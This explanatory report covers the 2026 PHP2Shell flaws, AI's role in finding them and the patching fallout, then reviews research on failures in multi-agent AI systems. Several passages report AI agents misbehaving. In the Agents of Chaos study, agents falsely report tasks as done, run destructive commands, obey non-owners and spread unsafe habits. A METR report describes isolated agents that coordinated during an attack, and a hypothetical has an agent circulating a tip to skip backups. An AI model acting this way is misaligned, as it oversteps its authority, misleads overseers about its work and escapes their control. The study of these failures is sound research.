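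PHP may underpin up to 70 percent of the world's websites, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Origo's *Milliónyi weboldalt érinthet a veszély* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives an estimate of 5.1 million internet-facing servers that use PHP. There are far fewer servers than websites because one server can hold many sites. The French hosting company OVHcloud, for example, runs more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers, an average of 1,200 each.

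### Two safeguards that clashed

PHP limits how much memory each request can use, so that one faulty page can't use up the server's memory. It also cleans up after every request, because the same process will serve the next visitor. If a request exceeds its limit, PHP stops processing it and goes straight to the clean-up.

The first flaw appeared when this jump happened while PHP was still preparing the request's data. The clean-up then treated half-finished records as complete. It was as if a fire alarm had sent a clerk home halfway through writing down a locker number, and the night cleaner had emptied whichever locker the partial number seemed to indicate. The second flaw was that, after a fatal error, PHP could keep a reference to memory that had belonged to one request, and a later request could use that reference.

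Under the right conditions, an attacker could exploit either flaw to run commands on the server without a password, and so read, change or delete its data. Security researchers named the pair PHP2Shell. PHP's *News Archive* (2026), which contains the official advisory, rates the risk highest where PHP runs inside Apache, a common web server. One attack demonstrated there worked before any of the website's own code ran, so the owner could not have prevented it by writing that code more carefully. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that for two other ways of running PHP, the only evidence of danger came from source-code analysis. Because the risk depended on how a website ran PHP, the share of websites that an attacker could have taken over was probably much smaller than the 70 percent that use the language.

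OVHcloud's *php2shell* traces both flaws to the way PHP interrupts a request that runs out of memory. The memory limit and the clean-up were each sensible but caused harm in combination, so the flaws are close to an interaction fault inside a single program. Whether the clean-up was defective depends on whether its designers meant it to handle incomplete data. Either way, the flaws were also latent defects.

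After the October patch, the PHP project disclosed a related flaw that shows interaction more clearly. It affects a site only when the site combines an unusual configuration setting, an application that changes this setting while running, and an optional feature left on. The project considered this combination so unlikely that it left the fix for its next regular release.

### Two years from suspicion to attack

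Hacktron reports that independent analysis traced the earliest affected code to PHP 5.4, which is more than ten years old, although the PHP project has not stated the full range of affected versions. The first signs of trouble came in 2024, when the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP for two months. The budget limited the audit to the most critical code, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing one of the faults Quarkslab had reported, a PHP developer noticed the memory-limit problem. The security team suspected that an attacker might be able to exploit it, but found no practical way to do so.

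The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the problem remained. The team designed several repairs, but each risked breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many extensions maintained by others. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, calls the delay "a structural failure". Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, wrote that officials "took no action" after the audit. That is too harsh, because the team had worked on repairs, but the problem still remained.

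On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began its own audit through an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack that exploited the same root cause. OpenAI reported that root cause the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported further methods of attack on 24 August.

The three reported discoveries were not fully independent. Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, and Wiz used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mint (2026). If the teams used the same model, that may be part of why they found the same flaw. An attacker with a similar model might have found it too.

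#### What people did and what AI did

Some reports credited the discovery to AI alone. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), for example, states that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the vulnerabilities. The more detailed accounts describe shared work:

| Task | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem in 2024 | A PHP developer found it while repairing another fault | No reported role |
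| Building Calif's attack | Calif's staff chose where to look and supplied expertise | Helped turn the problem into a working attack |
| Building Wiz's attacks | Wiz's researchers ran the investigation | Helped study the failures, refine the attacks and test patches |
| Repairing PHP | Developers made every decision and worked on every patch | Helped check reports and group those with the same cause |

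In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, the security consultant Daniel Card described Calif's choice of where to look. The Vanguard USA reports that Ryan Austin of Calif cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", and that Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said no attacker could have used the 2024 problem, "at least, not a human one".

Tzadik's remark goes further than the evidence. The PHP team failed to find an attack in two years and Calif found one in twelve days, which suggests that AI helped a great deal. But Calif also gave specialists time to concentrate on the problem, while PHP's few experts had many other duties. Ryan A. (2026) mentions in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* that Stefan Esser, a leading authority on PHP security twenty years ago, was joining Calif in May. Nobody has run the same audit with the same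 people and no AI, so AI's contribution can't be separated from the specialists'.

### The leak and the patch

The repair took ten weeks. Developers wrote over 10,000 lines of code and changed nearly 200 files, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the financial blogger Wolf Richter. The PHP project planned to release the patch on 22 October, after giving it privately to the companies that distribute PHP.

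On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online without technical details. The project then moved the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after the firm deleted it. The next morning the software company Chainguard released repaired copies of PHP more than six hours early, giving attackers a chance to work out the flaws from the repair, as Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports.

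Chainguard can't have started the attacks that followed, though it received much of the blame for them. Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, dates the first scanning tool named after the flaws to 3:59 a.m. UTC on 21 October in *PHP2Shell*, almost four hours before Chainguard's release. Amazon recorded an earlier attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, on 17 October, on a decoy server it runs to attract attackers. It does not know how that attacker learned of the flaws, but the leak of the reference numbers cannot be the explanation, because it came three days later.

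### Shutdowns, attempts and break-ins

The PHP project released the patch at 2 p.m. UTC on 21 October. Many organisations had already taken their websites offline as a precaution, and others did so while they installed the patch. The affected websites included those of London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's economic database. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely for these reasons. Australia's cyber-security agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws. These shutdowns, which did not require a successful attack, are the best-documented harm from PHP2Shell.

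Patching was harder for websites on old versions of PHP. Nearly 73 percent of installations used versions that no longer received regular updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026). The PHP project released minimal fixes for three of the old versions, and some hosting companies wrote their own for other versions. OVHcloud had to patch fifteen versions, eight of which had no official fix.

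Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and eventually millions. Automated tools spread quickly, but these counts are a poor measure of danger. Fastly recorded about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell by midday on 22 October, and the senders labelled about a third of them as defensive, such as companies' checks on whether servers still needed the patch. Attackers could label their requests falsely, but many security firms do make such checks. Some of the attack programs circulating before the patch also didn't work, according to the Czech report *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* from Root.cz.

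#### When attacks began to succeed

The Foundation at first reported that it had seen no successful attack. On 23 October its director, Elizabeth Barron, said more narrowly that it had no evidence of successful attacks before the disclosure or on patched sites. Later events made the first statement out of date but do not contradict the second.

On 24 October, attackers ran commands 35 times on three decoy servers belonging to the security researcher Adel Karimi. A second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. It established that criminals or spies could carry out the attack outside a laboratory, but Karimi had set up the servers in a way that favoured the attacker, so the finding did not show how easily attackers could break into an ordinary website.

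Four days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. The hackers had attacked targets in four countries and entered a network linked to the US government. About three weeks after the patch, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose owners had left the management pages open to the internet. The two counts may be compatible, since one victim can own several firewalls.

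The firewalls are a good example of a hidden shared dependency. Their owners may have thought of PHP as website software, and a search for vulnerable websites would have missed the firewalls.

Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks by 30 October. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* partly credits a protection that places a program's contents at unpredictable positions in memory, which makes this kind of flaw much harder to exploit. Patches, filters and shutdowns must also have prevented some break-ins, although nobody can know how many. Card warned that earlier break-ins might still come to light.

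### Side effects of the repair

On 17 November, the classified internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) slowed down. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a survey of November's outages by a writer on software failures, cites reports that a patch for the October PHP flaws triggered the slowdown. This explanation is official, but the agency has not described how the patch caused the problem.

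One correct patch to PHP could break programs that had worked for years. Before October, a PHP program that ran out of memory could still run a few final instructions, known as *shutdown functions*. After the patch, it stops at once. OVHcloud warned developers about this change.

Suppose a hotel's booking program marks a room as "being edited" while a clerk changes a reservation, and uses a shutdown function to remove the mark if something goes wrong. With the patch installed, a request that runs out of memory leaves the mark in place, and nobody else can book the room. The patch and the booking program both work as intended. A test of the patched program would miss the problem unless it made a request run out of memory during an edit. This example is invented, and there is no evidence that the NSA's network slowed for this reason.

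Temporary protections also carried risks. For owners who could not patch immediately, PHP suggested removing the memory limit that set off the first flaw. That limit stops a single request from exhausting a server, so the advisory also recommended setting a separate limit outside PHP. Owners who removed the first limit without setting the second would have reduced their risk of intrusion but made crashes more likely.

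### Did patching cause the November outages?

The NSA's slowdown came at the end of six days in which several large organisations had outages. Hochstein cites reports that Wall Street executives and the NSA told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the problems at the banks and the NSA to a rapid series of patches for AI-discovered flaws. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* presents the same explanation as a possibility.

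The operators' own explanations give it much less support:

| Operator and date | Cause given | Connection to patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Defect in a fix installed from July | A fix was involved, but its installation began before Calif's audit of PHP |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Disputed, but connected with a new network device | None reported |
| Workday (payroll software), 13 November | Backup site wrote to live databases | None reported |
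| Anthropic, 13 November | None found | Unknown |
| United Airlines, 16 November | None found | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug in hardware on its own premises | Unknown, because the bank did not say what introduced the bug |
| NSA, 17 November | Patch for the PHP flaws | Direct |
| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Unknown, because the purpose of the update is unclear |
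| Marriott, 17 November | None found | Unknown |

One of the nine has a reported connection to the October patches. Three have explanations that suggest other causes, and it is unclear whether the other five are connected. JPMorgan's bug and Apple's update could have come from urgent security work, but companies also install updates and introduce bugs in ordinary weeks.

Executives who spoke to Congress may know things that their companies have not published. They also have reason to prefer this explanation, because an outage caused by urgent repairs makes a company look more responsible than one caused by carelessness. The Cato commentary uses the outages to argue against heavy regulation of AI and doesn't identify which patches affected the banks.

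The general mechanism is still plausible. Suppose each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 100 in a month has about a 10 percent chance of at least one outage. If AI finds so many flaws that the bank has to install 400, the chance rises to 33 percent, even if its engineers test each patch as carefully as before. If they have to hurry, the risk per patch rises as well.

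To test the claim properly, researchers would need to count outages and patches before and after October across many organisations, including those that had no trouble. A list of outages in the news can't provide those counts. Journalists may also have paid more attention to smaller failures after Microsoft's outage and the grounding of US flights, which would make an ordinary week look unusual.

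### Are the old flaws running out?

PHP2Shell was one of several discoveries in 2026 that involved AI. In May, Calif described a 21-year-old PHP flaw that it had found by pairing AI models with human experts. Calif demonstrated a local attack, which requires access to the server, so that flaw was much less dangerous to ordinary websites. The Cato Institute reports that AI found a vulnerability in Java, another major programming language, less than a month after the PHP patch, but it does not say how old the Java flaw was.

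AI can also miss old flaws. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation arranged a scan of PHP with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. The foundation credits later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not the scan, with making the full danger clear. The scan may have had a different scope or received less guidance from experts, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models.

Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy expects more long-lived bugs to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Comparing what separate teams find is one way to estimate how much remains. If one team finds *a* flaws, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the second team found a fraction *c/a* of the flaws that the first team found. If it found the same fraction of all the flaws, the total is *ab/c*.

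Suppose two teams each find 20 flaws. If 10 are the same, the estimated total is 40, of which the teams have found 30. If only two are the same, the estimate is 200, and they have found just 38. It could therefore be a hopeful sign that several teams found the same PHP problem within two weeks. But if the teams shared an AI model, the estimated total will be too small. Calif and Wiz have not published full lists of what they found, so this calculation can't yet be made for PHP.

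The stock of flaws will shrink only if people repair them faster than they create them. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) describes a severe WordPress vulnerability that another company found with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. It affected only versions released since December 2025, so programmers had introduced it, or at least made it exploitable, recently. According to Barron, the PHP project now receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of contributors has not doubled. More code per reviewer could add new flaws even as AI helps find old ones.

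Between 1 July and 21 October, the PHP security team published 15 vulnerabilities and also had to review more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every published vulnerability. The project's foundation has only one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

More flaws also become easy to exploit as models improve. In 2024, PHP's developers knew about the memory problem but could not see how to exploit it. Other projects may have recorded similar problems that their developers set aside for the same reason. A better model could turn some of those into working attacks without finding any new flaws.

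Finding every flaw in PHP would not remove the flaws from the servers that run it. About 7.7 percent of PHP sites still use version 5, which the project stopped supporting in 2018. Those sites keep the old flaws even after the flaws become public, unless their hosting companies have written a patch, as OVHcloud did.

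## Networks of AI agents

PHP's memory limit and clean-up clashed inside one program, and the developers could read its code. In a *multi-agent system*, several AI agents divide up a task or act on the same material. The agents may belong to different owners, and an investigator may have only a log of what each one did. Such logs can be misleading. Years before AI agents, researchers disagreed about whether hundreds of thousands of apparent clashes in the logs of much simpler programs on Wikipedia were real.

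### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia allows approved programs, called bots, to correct spelling, remove vandalism and maintain links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined all the edits to 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They counted *reverts*, which undo someone's edits by restoring an earlier version of a page. Over the decade, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other people three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The researchers suspected this happened because the volunteers who ran the bots had no formal way to coordinate them.

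Part of the gap between 105 and three arises because bots make so many edits. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They still described many of the reverts as "sterile 'fights'", and news coverage repeated the idea.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed this. Both were experienced Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. They collected 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another, from seven language editions up to 2016. In the most dramatic episode, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. These were links between language editions, which had become redundant when Wikipedia started storing such links in a central database. The volunteers who oversee bots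 had approved their removal.

Even when one bot restores exactly what another has changed, the two may be cooperating. Geiger and Halfaker traced one such case on a page that forwards readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States:

1. An editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash in its title, so the forwarding page pointed to an outdated title.
2. A bot called Xqbot updated the forwarding page.
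3. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces.
4. A second bot, DarknessBot, updated the forwarding page again, which returned it to its state before Xqbot's edit.

The log shows DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, but only the two editors disagreed about the title. The bots were doing the same job with the same code, and either would have made the other's edit if it had arrived first.

Most of the reverts showed few signs of conflict. Half of those in articles came more than 62 days after the original edit, and in 93.9 percent of cases the reverted bot never responded. Geiger and Halfaker classified the reverts by the notes bots leave with their edits, and checked samples by hand. They concluded that at most 4 percent of the reverts in articles, and probably about 0.5 percent, were conflicts.

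Two of the real conflicts had different causes. Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote some links in a long form, which FrescoBot was designed to shorten. They undid each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. This was a pure interaction fault, since both bots worked as designed and their developers did not disagree about the goal. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT kept restoring them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. CyberBot II's notes still described its edits as rescuing sources, because they recorded what its developer had expected it to do.

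Geiger and Halfaker have the better argument because they examined what the edits did. Their 0.5 percent may be somewhat low, since it counts only reverts made within 180 days and pairs that reverted each other more than once on a page. It also depends partly on the notes, and CyberBot II's case shows that these can be wrong. But these weaknesses probably did not hide many fights. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they had observed ended after 2013, when the central database took over the links.

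Wikipedia's bots had narrow tasks and developers who had to answer complaints. An AI agent can have a much broader task and choose its own steps, so it can be harder to say which of its actions are routine.

### Errors that the next agent accepts

Suppose three AI agents plan a trip. The first misreads a museum's website and reports that the museum is open on Mondays. The second plans the trip for a Monday, and the third buys non-refundable train tickets. The second and third agents work correctly with the information they receive. The third never reads the website, so it has no evidence that the date is wrong.

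Longer chains create more opportunities for error. If each of five agents has a 2 percent chance of adding a mistake and none checks the others, about 10 percent of the results will contain a mistake (1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096). If each agent catches half of the mistakes that reach it, the figure falls to about 4 percent.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks, with six experts examining the runs. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Their full collection contains 1,642 runs. The systems failed 41 to 86.7 percent of the time, depending on the system and the tasks.

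Those rates are out of date, because the agents used models several generations old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also don't show how many failures came from the interaction between agents, since one agent working alone might have failed at the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues note that multi-agent systems often did little better than single agents on popular tests, which suggests that the extra agents often added little, but not that they made the results worse.

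*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 runs for smaller errors that did not decide a run's outcome by themselves. Of these runs, 1,048 came from Cemri and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent. At least one such error occurred in 54.3 percent of successful runs and 75.2 percent of failed ones. An AI model labelled what happened to each of the 3,044 errors.

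| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| It had no real effect, or ended for an incidental reason such as a retry or timeout | 36.6% |
| The agent that made it corrected it | 20.3% |
| The agents carried it forward without repairing it | 17.6% |
| The agent that made it found another way to do the task | 14.3% |
| A managing agent redirected the work | 9.8% |
| Another agent, not a manager, repaired it | 1.4% |

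Agents other than a manager repaired only 42 errors, while 536 went forward unrepaired. Adding agents to a system therefore doesn't guarantee that they will check each other's work. The comparison is a little unfair because some systems give agents more opportunity to review each other than others do. In one case, an agent in the MetaGPT system wrote software tests that would have crashed, and a reviewing agent corrected them.

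The 17.6 percent figure may understate the danger because the study excluded any error that decided the outcome by itself. The count of errors is probably also too low, because two people who checked 45 of the runs found 21 errors that the model had missed, although they agreed with most of those it had found.

#### Does repairing an error help?

To find out whether these errors mattered, Huang and colleagues restored runs to the point where an error occurred and let the agents continue with either the error or another model's correction. They needed both versions because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by chance. On one set of mathematics problems, 42.1 percent of failed runs succeeded when restarted with the error still in place.

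Correcting the error rescued substantially more runs in four of the seven combinations of agent system and test. The largest gain was on general-knowledge questions, where MetaGPT's rescue rate rose from 1 to 47.2 percent. The other three combinations showed no clear benefit, and in one of them, which used a web research test, the rate fell slightly.

This is better evidence that errors influence later steps than a comparison of successful and failed runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and it is a stronger model than many of those that ran the agents, so its corrections might have added useful reasoning as well as removing the error. Corrections from the agents' own model would separate the two effects.

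#### Tracing a failure to its source

Even with a complete log, investigators may disagree about which agent caused a failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read logs of failed runs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then settled every disagreement through discussion, but agreement reached that way is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between independent judgments.

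Hidden faults are difficult to find partly because faulty runs often finish without an error message, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems. It also compared AI judges and found that they could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same answer.

A log can also omit the kind of fault an investigator is looking for. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a program that detects one type of fault between agents working at the same time. It found none in 600 of Cemri and colleagues' runs, so the true rate in such runs is probably below 0.61 percent. But those logs record conversations and tool use, whereas the program looks for clashes over shared data. The result therefore provides little reassurance about agents that all edit one database, where a fault like the one between Amazon's two Enactors could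 occur.

### Instructions that spread through messages

An error in a chain of agents usually travels in one direction. An instruction can spread much further if agents write to each other freely. Suppose one of hundreds of agents in an office writes, "Skip the backup before changing a file. It saves time. Tell the others." Each agent that adopts the tip sends it to ten more. If each recipient has a 5 percent chance of adopting it, each adopter persuades an average of 0.5 others, and the tip dies out. At 20 percent, each adopter persuades an average of two, and the sixth round adds about 64 new adopters.

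AT&T's switch resets in 1990 had the same threshold of one, but a written instruction can be harder to stop than a reset. Agents may reword the instruction, so a filter that looks for the original sentence will miss later versions. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also pass the instruction on long after someone has deleted the first message. The sender may be an attacker or an agent that found a shortcut.

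*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* argues that interaction between agents can make failures that single agents already have more or less common, and can also create failures that only a group can have. In the office, one careless agent puts its own files at risk. If the tip spreads, there may be no backups left when they're needed.

The best evidence that unsafe habits can spread this way comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tested agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and they could manage files and run commands on a computer. Some researchers made ordinary requests, while others tried to cause trouble.

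The study describes eleven cases. Among other failures, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that it had not. CyberBot II's notes were wrong in the same way, but a Wikipedia bot's note is fixed text written by its developer, while an AI agent composes a new report each time. Another agent may then read that report and act on it.

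Because these experiments used real systems, they are much stronger evidence than the invented office. They don't show how often such failures happen in normal use, because the researchers were looking for problems and chose cases to illustrate them. The study also includes some attempts that failed.

### Many agents with the same weakness

Agents can also fail together without exchanging any messages. Suppose three agents check each invoice a company receives, and the company pays if at least two approve. Each agent wrongly approves 10 percent of fraudulent invoices. The protection that the vote provides depends on whether they miss the same ones:

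| How the agents' errors overlap | Fraudulent invoices the company pays |
|---|---|
| Each agent errs independently | 2.8% |
| Half of each agent's errors are common to all three | 5.8% |
| All three agents make exactly the same errors | 10% |

In the middle case, the company can't solve the problem by adding more agents of the same kind, because they will all approve the 5 percent of fraudulent invoices that they all misjudge. Copies of one model would probably fall between the first and last rows, because their output is partly random and each copy may have different instructions.

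Using models from different companies should reduce the overlap but may not remove it, since the six coding agents that Wu and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same tasks. *MAESTRO* found that each model it tested had its own characteristic ways of failing. This gives some support to mixing models, but two models could still fail on the same task in different ways.

Different models also disagree when they look for errors. In a further check, Huang and colleagues had four models from different companies look for errors in 90 runs. The main model's findings included most of the errors that at least three of the models identified, but nearly a third of its findings lacked that level of agreement. Some of those may have been false alarms, and others real errors that only one or two models noticed. Comparing models can't reveal an error that all of them miss.

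Discussion between agents can undo the benefit of mixing them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting experiments in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised each other's work, and the pressure to agree suppressed one agent's correct minority view. In another, agents seeking a consensus settled near the midpoint. A third group worked in sequence and gave a confident estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

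These cases show why counting agreement can be misleading. Five agents that reach the same answer separately provide more evidence for it than five that have read each other's answers. But these are individual cases, so they don't establish how often discussion makes a group worse.

### A power grid run by agents

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, by three researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, considers what could happen if AI agents traded electricity on a *smart grid*, a power grid that uses digital communication to coordinate supply and demand. The paper identifies four patterns that could emerge as the agents interact: herding, tacit collusion, chaotic prices and communication that nobody designed.

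To illustrate herding, suppose 100,000 homes each have a battery that charges at 5 kilowatts, controlled by an agent that starts charging it when the latest price is below 10 cents. The price is 8 cents when no battery is charging and 12 cents when they all are.

1. The price is 8 cents, so every agent starts charging. This adds 500 megawatts (MW) of demand.
2. The price rises to 12 cents, so every agent stops.
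3. The price falls to 8 cents, and the cycle starts again.

Each agent tries to save its owner money, but together they switch 500 MW on and off every time the price changes. If the agents had different price limits, some batteries would keep charging while others waited, and the price could settle. A widely used model could make the problem worse by giving thousands of households similar limits. But an agent that learned from experience, unlike one that followed a fixed rule, might discover that waiting a few minutes was cheaper.

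For such a pattern to cause a blackout, trading has to change the physical flow of power enough for protective equipment to respond. The evidence for each link varies:

| Link | What could happen on the grid | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | Many batteries charge or stop together | Observed failure without AI: data centres in Virginia disconnected together because of similar protection settings |
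| Tacit collusion | Agents that sell stored power learn to hold it back until prices rise | Scenario: the example of two kettle shops shows only that high prices can last |
| Chaotic prices | Different agents keep reacting to each other's bids | Observed failure without machine learning: the Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Undesigned communication | Agents use their bids as signals to each other | Scenario on a power grid |
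| Physical cascade | Equipment disconnects and pushes the rest of the grid beyond its limits | Observed failure without AI decisions: the Iberian blackout of 2025 |

There is evidence for several links in this chain separately, but not for the whole chain. The Virginia data centres were reacting to voltage and the traders of 2010 to share prices, and nobody has reported AI agents turning a price swing into a blackout. The 500 MW in the example is also only a third of the load that left the Virginia grid in July 2024, and that loss did little harm.

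Some evidence from outside the power industry suggests that AI agents can communicate and coordinate in ways nobody planned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had coordinated during the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Agents that trade power would have fewer ways to communicate if they could only submit bids, but they could still use bids as signals if other agents learned to interpret them.

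The scenario is therefore most useful as a list of things for an operator to measure before agents control much of a grid, such as how many agents use the same model and how closely their demand rises and falls together.

### How experts rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 risks over the following five years. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their ratings.

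The experts did not consider multi-agent risks among the five most severe, which were AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

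Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise expert opinion and do not measure real frequencies. The categories also overlap. If competition led a company to release agents too early and those agents together caused a blackout, an expert could reasonably count the blackout under more than one risk.

A risk outside the top five can still be large. On the study's scale, a loss of between $100 million and $10 billion counts as "severe", one level below catastrophic. Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 would qualify. The experts gave their ratings before *Agents of Chaos* and the other experiments of 2026 appeared, so the ranking might be different now.

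## Finding and containing hidden interactions

Engineers can look for harmful combinations before release and limit the damage from those they miss. Most recorded software failures required only a few conditions to occur together, so a small set of well-chosen tests can expose many such failures.

### Covering combinations with few tests

*Combinatorial testing* arranges the tests so that every small combination of settings occurs in at least one of them. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 possible combinations, but a single test tries out 45 pairs of settings at once. Six tests are enough to try every pair in all four ways. In this table, 1 means on and 0 means off:

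| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each setting is on in three of the last five tests, and no two settings have the same three. Any two settings are on together at least once, because two groups of three out of five must overlap, and each is on at least once while the other is off, because the groups differ. Thirteen tests are enough to cover every combination of three settings.

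Testing combinations of only a few inputs at a time eliminates more tests as the system grows. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10^20 combinations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of values for any four inputs.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) bases its method on 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development. One condition was enough to trigger 67 percent of the failures, while 93 percent required no more than two and 98 percent no more than three. Earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server found a similar pattern. But in the medical study, only 109 of 342 product recalls had records detailed enough to count the conditions. Failures with complicated causes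 may be harder to describe, so the counts could make failures look simpler than they are.

Testing only pairs can miss 10 to 40 percent of faults, or more. NASA's Deep Space 1 mission used software that planned the spacecraft's operations without human help. Pair tests detected over 80 percent of two types of bug in the planner, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces.

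### Conditions missing from the list

Combinatorial tests cover only the conditions that somebody has listed. Microsoft's 2026 outage required reduced capacity, extra Teams traffic and a daily peak, and the defect was worse on servers with many cores. A list of software settings would include none of these four conditions. Treated as yes-or-no conditions, they have only 16 combinations, which is few enough to test in principle, but each test would need realistic traffic on the right hardware.

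Load, hardware and timing therefore belong on the list. The 2010 guide notes that new errors often appear in software that has run for months when usage jumps or the software moves to a different platform. It gives the example of a router that fails only when it uses a particular protocol and traffic exceeds a certain rate. Timing is harder to include. AT&T's switches failed only when two messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, and Kuhn and colleagues caution that their method may work less well for software that depends on real-time behaviour or the order of events.

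A tester must also be able to recognise a failure. A test that checks each of the family's three home rules will pass when the window opens, because the window rule has worked correctly. To find the fault, the tester needs a requirement for the whole house, such as "no window opens while everyone is out".

Learned behaviour also makes testing harder. Testers normally divide a continuous quantity such as temperature into a few ranges and assume that the software treats all values within a range alike. This is reasonable for a rule with a threshold of 28 °C, but a trained model may respond differently to two inputs that look equivalent to the tester. Kuhn suggests measuring how much of the variation in real-world conditions the tests have covered. Developers could then see which conditions have had little testing, although the measurement can't account for conditions that nobody has thought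 of.

### Checking a design against a model

*Model checking* is better suited to faults that depend on the order of events. An engineer writes a simplified mathematical description of the steps each program can take, and a rule that must always hold. A checking program then follows every possible order of steps in the description and reports any that break the rule.
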